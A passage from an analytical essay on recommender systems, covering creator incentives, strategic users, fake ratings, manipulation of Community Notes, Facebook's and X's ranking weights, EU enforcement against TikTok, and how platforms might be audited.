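The utilitarian sum gives B the largest reward, but only if B overtakes A. Nash welfare and maximin also reward smaller improvements. However, maximin cuts B's impressions from 667 to 526 when B's click rate rises from 5% to 9%, so a creator paid per impression would earn more under maximin by making worse work.

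In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026) work out the best way to divide exposure among creators who choose the quality of their items. In their model, all users agree on which items are better, all creators face the same costs, and the system shows each item with a probability fixed by its rank. If every rank gets the same exposure, no creator makes any effort.

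The best rule depends on the goal. Always showing the top item maximises the quality of what users see, but maximising the average quality of everything creators upload may require sharing exposure much more evenly. If each further improvement takes more effort than the last, the best rule for average quality gives nothing to the last-ranked creator and equal shares to everyone else. For a mixture of the two goals, the best rule can give extra exposure to the top item, but the ranks between first and last still get equal shares.

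This gives some support to spreading exposure widely, as long as creators still have something to lose by doing badly. But the model assumes all users have the same taste, so it can't show how to treat a creator with a small, devoted audience.

### Competition and variety

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, users have different tastes. Creators choose a genre as well as a level of quality, and the system shows each user the best match. The cost of an item is its quality raised to a power β, so a higher β makes high quality more expensive.

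Suppose half the users care only about drama and half only about comedy. If β is at most 2, there is an equilibrium in which all creators make the same even mixture of drama and comedy. If β is above 2, creators specialise, because being good at both costs too much. The threshold is higher when the groups' tastes overlap, because one item can please both more easily. It does not depend on the number of creators.

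When all creators choose one genre, competition leads them to the one that maximises users' Nash welfare, even though no one set out to reach that compromise. Creators make no profit in this case, but they can when they specialise, because each genre then has less competition. Personalised ranking does not guarantee variety by itself, because variety also depends on production costs.

Here too no pure equilibrium exists, because either of two tied creators could win by improving slightly. The results instead describe creators who choose at random from a range of genres and qualities.

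*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) suggests that competition among creators may destroy less user welfare than in earlier models, where the best possible welfare could be twice what users got. It proves that if the system shows each user *K* items, the best possible welfare is at most 1 + O(1/log K) times what users get. This guarantee improves slowly as lists grow longer. To halve the possible excess over 1, a platform would have to go from showing 10 items to showing about 100. The result requires that *K* is more than one, that users' choices are somewhat random, and that creators compete for engagement rather than exposure.

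How a system estimates users' tastes also affects what creators make. Recommenders usually limit how much a few clicks can change their estimate of a user's tastes, a technique called regularisation. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, find that platforms should do this less when creators respond to the estimates. A plausible reason is that errors in the estimates then affect what creators make as well as what users see. In their simplest model, the difference is clear for users who like popular content and small for those who prefer niche content. Weaker regularisation also did better in simulations with film ratings and Amazon reviews.

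*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) studies platforms that use exposure to motivate creators. When creators have private information, those who take part make less effort, and whole categories of content may disappear. This adds to the problem of small creators exaggerating how large an audience they need to stay.

Generative AI may also move content away from users' tastes. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a platform where some creators always use AI. In this model, no payment scheme of the type studied can make the mix of content match what consumers want unless the AI's output already matches it. *CHASE* (2026) simulates creators who use one language model to rewrite documents for a second model that ranks them. Over 20 rounds, the link between high rank and high quality changed, although the ranking model stayed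 the same. According to the paper, this does not show what happens on real search or recommendation services.

These results show that a designer can't judge an exposure rule only by how it divides attention among existing items. They do not show which rule is best in practice, because that depends on creators' costs, what creators know and how they earn money.

### Users who train their own feeds

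Boutilier and colleagues expect creators to behave more strategically than users, but a preregistered experiment suggests that users also behave strategically quite often. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. They told half to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's tastes. After a warm-up session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, or to how long they listened. The player actually chose every song in these sessions at random.

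Participants who were told that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who did not. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, apparently to give the system more information.

Some participants may have followed what sounded like instructions. If they only wanted better recommendations, the information about the algorithm should have affected those who expected recommendations more than those who didn't, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. Obedience explains less of the difference in behavior between these two groups, since nobody had told either group to skip songs.

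In a survey afterwards, about 47% of respondents described adapting their behaviour on real platforms. Some avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that their feeds would not fill with similar ones, and others used private browsing or kept several accounts. The percentage is rough because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and its results varied widely between sessions.

These findings weaken the case for treating clicks as revealed preferences. If people press "like" more often under a new algorithm, they may be enjoying its choices more or trying to correct them. But the findings do not refute Boutilier and colleagues. Creators may still be more strategic than users, and many users who steer their feeds are helping the system learn what they like, which need not harm anyone else.

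Users also try to change other people's feeds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* cites research on TikTok users who changed what they followed and shared to resist the suppression of marginalised groups. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey in which 32 of 100 people said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence others' feeds.

Fedorova and colleagues show that such campaigns can help. In their model, a system with limited data learns the majority's tastes but misses a minority's, so it recommends popular items to everyone. If enough majority users interact with a niche item, the system starts recommending it to the people who want it. If they interact with it too much, the system infers that they like it themselves. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, a campaign for ten niche books and their authors improved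 recommendations for the readers it was meant to help and barely changed overall accuracy. The campaign involved 80% of the users who mostly read popular books.

Misreporting can make a recommender fairer. But the system cannot easily distinguish a campaign for neglected authors from one that promotes a bad product, and organised groups could similarly use negative reviews to push an item down the rankings.

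### Fake ratings

Sellers can open many accounts and rate their own products highly. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2018) compares how well different methods cope with this. Methods that rely on the most similar users are vulnerable, because fake accounts can pose as similar users. Methods the paper calls linear do better. Their predictions are a weighted mixture of those the system would make from honest data alone and from fake data alone. As a user rates more products, the predictions from honest data usually match that user's ratings better, so their weight grows.

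They prove that for linear methods

average distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r)),

where *n* is the number of products the user has rated and *r* is the share of the data that is fake. Distortion here measures how far the fake data shifts the predicted probabilities. Suppose 10% of ratings are fake and the system would otherwise be right 80% of the time. It can stay right at least 75% of the time by waiting until each user has rated 21 products. However, this guarantee is an average over products and does not protect any particular one, which matters when a group wants to promote a single item.

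### Manufactured agreement on Community Notes

Community Notes requires a note to have support from both sides, but coordinated raters can imitate that support. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such raters could push a note's general helpfulness score over the threshold of 0.40. The study added simulated ratings to real notes less than two weeks old, taken from data released in January 2025.

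| Notes with a score below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could push over the threshold |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (low enough to count as not helpful) | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2–31.6% |

The higher figure in each range assumes the coordinated raters can appear to hold more extreme views. The notes most at risk already had fairly high scores. Some of these may be good notes with few ratings, because the formula gives such notes low scores.

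The study covers only the core formula. As further safeguards, X looks for groups of accounts that rate alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires several helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. X also asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and while working on the study, the team added a check that calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone. If the second score differs too much from the main score, X does not publish the note. This makes manipulation harder because a group can't choose which of its members X will ask.

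Four of the seven researchers, including Baxter, work on Community Notes, so they were able to put the new check into use before publishing the study. They also have an interest in showing that the system is safe. The researchers acknowledge that some defences, such as raising the threshold or requiring more ratings, would delay good notes.

### When a "Not Helpful" rating helps

Selvam and colleagues also found that rating a note "Not Helpful" can raise its score. This is another failure of monotonicity, the reverse of Laprevotte's example, in which support hurt a note.

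A graph with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side shows why. The formula in effect draws a straight line through the points, and the note's score depends on the line's height at the neutral viewpoint in the middle. If all the raters so far are moderately on the left and like the note, and someone further left then rates it unhelpful, the line tilts upwards towards the right and becomes higher in the middle. The model now predicts higher ratings from people further right, although none of them has rated the note.

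X's formula lacks a protection that a simple vote would have. A decision on one note has only two outcomes, publish or don't publish, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply. With two outcomes, any monotonic rule makes honest voting the best choice for someone who cares only about that note. Under X's formula, a critic's honest rating can occasionally help a note get published. This takes an unusual pattern of ratings, so it is probably a smaller problem than coordinated accounts. A monotonic rule would not stop fake accounts either, because its guarantee assumes that each person votes once.

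### Biased raters without a conspiracy

Ordinary bias can also cause errors. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note was. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When most raters saw only a few notes, which is more realistic, it failed to publish more than 40% of them in every condition they tried, even with honest raters.

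When some raters were much more generous than others, the algorithm missed over 80% of the helpful notes. Almost 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful when the notes were highly polarised. Results improved when raters tended to rate notes from the opposite side, which suggests that X could reduce errors by asking people to rate notes they would not normally choose.

Truong and colleagues also simulated raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful, without coordinating. The algorithm excludes people whose ratings often disagree with the final decisions, which works while such raters are rare. Once they make up about 12% of all raters, they shift those decisions, so the algorithm no longer excludes them. In the simulation, it then published none of the helpful notes. Raters who target notes from one side can suppress them if they make up 5–20% of all raters.

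These simulations are better at finding weak points than at estimating real error rates. Their worst conditions do not match the earlier study of COVID-19 notes, in which almost all the published notes were accurate. But accuracy among published notes does not measure how many good notes the algorithm missed.

### Testing rules against people who adapt

A short test with unsuspecting users can't show whether a rule will still work once people understand it. A music service, for example, could test this by explaining to a random group of artists how it divides exposure, then comparing their new songs with those of other artists after a year. Listeners who don't know which group a song came from should judge its quality, because the artists would be trying to raise the recommender's own measures. If the informed artists made more varied or better-liked music, that would be evidence that the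 rule works even when artists understand it, which simulations can't provide.

The same approach would work for users. A platform could tell some of them which actions affect their feeds and later ask everyone how satisfied they are. Cen and colleagues list as an open question whether strategic behaviour makes users better off. If it does, a platform has a reason to explain its signals to all users. If informed users change their behaviour but are no more satisfied, asking users directly what they want may work better than relying on clicks.

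X could invite outside researchers to try to manipulate a closed copy of Community Notes with all its safeguards running. They could run the same attacks on Laprevotte's rule and on a simple supermajority, using the same notes and the same number of hostile accounts. Experts should also check a sample of the notes each rule rejects, since a rule can resist manipulation simply by publishing very few notes.

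## Who should set the trade-offs when the platform has a stake

Social choice theory usually assumes that whoever runs a voting rule has no interest in the result. But a platform earns money from the attention its ranking formula produces. It also chooses the formula's weights and can rewrite the formula, which creators and raters can only try to exploit.

Burke and Abdollahpouri classify recommenders partly by the platform's own interests. A *neutral* platform gains or loses nothing from which items it recommends. Other platforms add their own interests, as when a shop promotes high-margin products. Some pursue a goal beyond anyone's immediate preferences, such as following a curriculum on an educational site. A ranking formula alone does not show which kind of platform wrote it, because the same high weight on replies could reflect users' wish for conversation or the company's wish to keep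 them on the site.

### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interaction

In January 2018 the head of Facebook's feed, Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that it would give priority to posts that start conversations. The *Wall Street Journal* reporters Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, later described the point system that Facebook used internally to measure success:

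| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Merril and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook's ranking algorithm had counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes since 2017. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. If one post gets 100 likes and another gets 30 angry reactions, the angry post scores higher under the older values, by 150 points to 100, but gets at most 60 points under the later ones.

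Mark Zuckerberg presented the 2018 change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. The internal documents show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, and the results were mixed on both. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful, but in repeated surveys that summer many said their feeds had got worse.

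The change also affected people who had no say in it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had raised its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, according to Facebook researchers. The estimate is weak evidence that the algorithm caused the rise, since a party has reason to blame Facebook for its own tone. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

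The clearest sign of a conflict of interest is Facebook's response to a proposed fix. The formula boosted posts predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook removed this boost for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. When staff proposed a wider change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to an internal memo, said Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

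### What X's published code reveals

X has published its weights voluntarily. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the August 2026 release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. These are the main weights, as listed by Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
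| Replying, quoting or sending by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

After the release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X added a note the next day to correct them. As in the 2023 formula, the weights apply to predicted probabilities for one viewer, not to counts of past actions. X also said that the average probability of a report is over a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012.

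The code also contains decisions about creators and advertisers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to trace the code, reports that X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. X can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around position 15. The platform's commercial interest can directly change the order too, because after ranking, X may reorder posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable posts.

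Published code lets outsiders check what a company says about itself. 404 Media reported that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said that this was "no longer true". The August code gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, compared with 27 times in 2023. On original posts, the reply weight rises from the usual 5 to 20 when the reader and author follow each other, which is 40 times the weight of a like. The published weights still favour replies over likes, though part of the gap may only make up for replies being rarer.

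### What the code leaves out

The formula is public, but the probabilities it uses come from a neural network called Phoenix. X published the model's design and training code. The anonymous guide *What's missing* notes that the release omits the live model's trained values, the advertising auction, and several of the cutoffs for filtering posts.

The omission matters because a small change in one prediction can outweigh a large change in another. When Phoenix's estimate of the probability that someone will copy a link rises by one percentage point, the score rises by 0.2. The probability of a like would have to rise by 40 percentage points to have the same effect. A model that slightly overestimated how often people share one party's posts could therefore favour that party, even though every published weight treated the parties alike.

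Researchers raised this problem before the August release. One says in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* that decisions are moving into neural networks that even the company's engineers do not fully understand. Gregor Wiedemann likewise considers a version built on such a model less transparent than it seems in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, because favouritism is easier to spot in an explicit rule.

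Readers also can't tell from the code whether X runs it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July 2026 to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the published code. Social Media Today reports that Musk promised in 2023 to keep the public version up to date and did not, which gives some reason for caution about the new promise.

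### The case for leaving it to the platform

Competition limits how far a platform can neglect its users. An employee gave this as a business reason for the 2018 change in an internal Facebook video, saying people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people may keep returning to a feed that serves them badly, as long as it is slightly better than nothing. Competition also does little for people outside the platform, and many creators cannot leave without losing their audience. The news site Topix, which got most of its traffic from Facebook, lost 53% of its visitors in the first half of 2018.

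Companies also know their systems better than outsiders do. A regulator who made the mistake about 468 likes might order X to cut the penalty for reports, and the system would then almost ignore a rare but important signal. Facebook's own data scientists found the problems with its 2018 formula and designed remedies. This supports giving companies a large part in designing any solution, but they may not choose the remedy that is best for everyone. Facebook's leaders had their scientists' findings and still put the interaction metric first.

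Platforms also have the advantage of speed, since a company can respond to a crisis within days. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* points out that platforms adjust their weights often, so a law that fixed particular weights would soon be out of date. Publishing the weights also helps people game the system. Social Media Today, for example, concluded from X's new weights that the best way to reach more people is to get them to share links.

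The free-expression argument for letting platforms set the trade-offs is harder to answer with better rules. A newspaper may choose its front page, and a platform can claim the same freedom for its feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own content standards to a feed, but it left open whether this holds for algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. The claim to editorial freedom is therefore weaker for a platform that says it only predicts clicks than for one that promotes what it thinks is worth reading.

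Governments also have a stake, because feeds carry criticism of those in power. In June 2018 senior US Republicans, including the party's chair, met Facebook executives to complain about the new algorithm. Officials who could set ranking weights would have a conflict of interest as serious as the company's.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly avoids fixing weights. It places three main duties on recommenders:

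- **Disclosure (Article 27):** a platform must explain in its terms the main parameters of its recommender, why some matter more than others, and any options users have to change them.
- **A choice without profiling (Article 38):** the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.
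- **Risk assessment (Articles 34 and 35):** the largest platforms must assess at least once a year whether their services create systemic risks, for example to elections, fundamental rights or mental health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

The duties differ in how much they constrain the platform. A company can satisfy the first by clearly explaining a self-serving formula. The second helps people who choose the alternative, but most may keep the default, as with other user controls. Only the third can require a company to change the ranking most people see.

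The European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, has begun to use the third duty against TikTok. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that features such as infinite scroll broke the law. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A second finding in July concerned the protection of children's accounts.

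The third finding, on 6 November 2026, was about the recommender itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based ranking. The officials said that TikTok had recognised some of the risks in its own assessments without analysing them properly, and found that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while.

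The case tests the boundary between regulating a design and regulating speech. Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They were concerned about repetition and said they did not want TikTok to remove the videos. But showing lawful videos less often still reduces their audience, so a defender of editorial freedom can reasonably ask how far the power to require this extends.

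The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. This would help someone who cannot stop watching videos they regret. Some conflicts would remain, since Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences gave people less hostile but more one-sided political feeds. A proposed law, the KIDS Act, would go less far and forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when recommending content to children.

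None of the three findings is final. TikTok can contest the evidence, and if the Commission confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of annual global revenue.

### A public claim on the objective

Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, argue that people should have a claim on what the largest recommenders optimise. They reason that these platforms perform a public function, so citizens have a legitimate interest in how the platforms perform it, beyond their interest as customers. Drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, they say that recommenders should promote self-determination and self-development, under conditions that include political equality and publicity. They criticise the approach to recommenders in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and propose the new right as both an alternative standard and a guide to interpreting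 existing laws.

The premise is most plausible where a few feeds carry much of a country's political discussion, and least plausible for a small shop's product recommendations. A critic could accept it and still prefer private control, since newspapers also serve the public without letting it choose their front pages. That comparison is limited because platforms, unlike newspapers, use a record of each reader's behaviour to choose what that reader sees.

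Even a recognised right to self-determination would not settle how to weigh people's competing interests. A user who wants a one-sided political feed and a neighbour who wants less hostile politics can both appeal to it. The right would make the platform accountable for how it treated both interests, but someone would still have to choose an aggregation rule.

### When a vote hides the designer's choices

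Letting the public vote may not solve this problem, because whoever designs the vote can control much of its result. In the three-film majority cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the group votes on two films and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, the final winner is B, and if it starts with A and B, the final winner is C. Whoever sets the order can therefore make any of the three films win, even if every vote is counted honestly. This is called *agenda-setting*.

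A platform can do this without a cycle by choosing the options. Suppose every user prefers a feed ranked by survey answers to a mixed feed, and a mixed feed to one ranked by engagement. The platform earns least from the survey feed. If it puts only the other two on the ballot, the mixed feed wins unanimously, and the platform can truthfully say that its users chose it.

The outcome also depends on who gets a vote and how much each vote counts. Suppose 30 heavy users each spend five hours a week on the app and want the engagement feed, while 70 light users each spend one hour and want the mixed feed. The mixed feed wins 70 to 30 if each user gets one vote, but the engagement feed wins 150 to 70 if votes are weighted by hours. A company that judges its experiments by total activity similarly gives heavy users extra influence. Neither method counts people who don't use the app but live with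 its effects on politics.

A platform can settle a question before anyone votes by choosing what to measure. In its measure of "meaningful social interactions", Facebook decided that a significant comment was worth 30 likes. If it had then asked users how to increase "meaningful social interactions", the name would have suggested that they were voting for something good.

X's invitation to outside programmers raises a similar concern. Its head of product, Keith Coleman, said that X would consider code changes from the public. Good suggestions could improve the feed, but X still decides which to accept.

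One interested party's control of the agenda is a reason to distrust the label "democratic", whether a company or a government organises the vote. It is a weaker objection to voting itself, because a company that decides alone makes all the same choices about options, people and measures. Voters would have more control if they could add options to the ballot and if the organiser published the results under other counting methods. In the food delivery project, for instance, participants helped set the groups' vote shares, and anyone can recalculate the outcome with different shares.

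### What an audit would need to show

Auditors should first check that the platform runs the rule it describes. X could give them the predicted probabilities and final order for a random sample of feeds. They could then recompute the scores from the published weights, apply the later adjustments and look for posts in unexplained positions. To test the model itself, they could submit the same post under different authors' names and compare the predictions. A difference would not prove favouritism, because readers respond differently to different authors. Auditors would also need to check whether the predictions match what readers then do.

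Regulators do not always need a platform's code to gather evidence about its effects. The Commission's investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and used TikTok's internal documents. They said this gave them enough information without the exact algorithm. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for the tests, but this also makes the tests harder for independent researchers to check.

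An auditor would need to see the changes a company tested and rejected, as well as those it launched, to judge whether it puts its own interests first. Suppose a test shows that a change would cut views of false posts by 10% and comments by 1%. A company that rejects the change may value the comments more, though a single decision could have other explanations. A record of hundreds of decisions would show roughly how much harm the company accepts to protect its metrics. Companies should register these tests before they know the results. Otherwise, they could hand over only the flattering ones.

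Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works and lets vetted researchers request data for studying systemic risks. Access remains contested, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

Some of the most useful evidence already exists inside companies. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which said that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with everyone else would show whether the changes worked and how much they reduced viewing time. If TikTok had evidence that the changes helped, the comparison would also show how long it kept withholding them after that.
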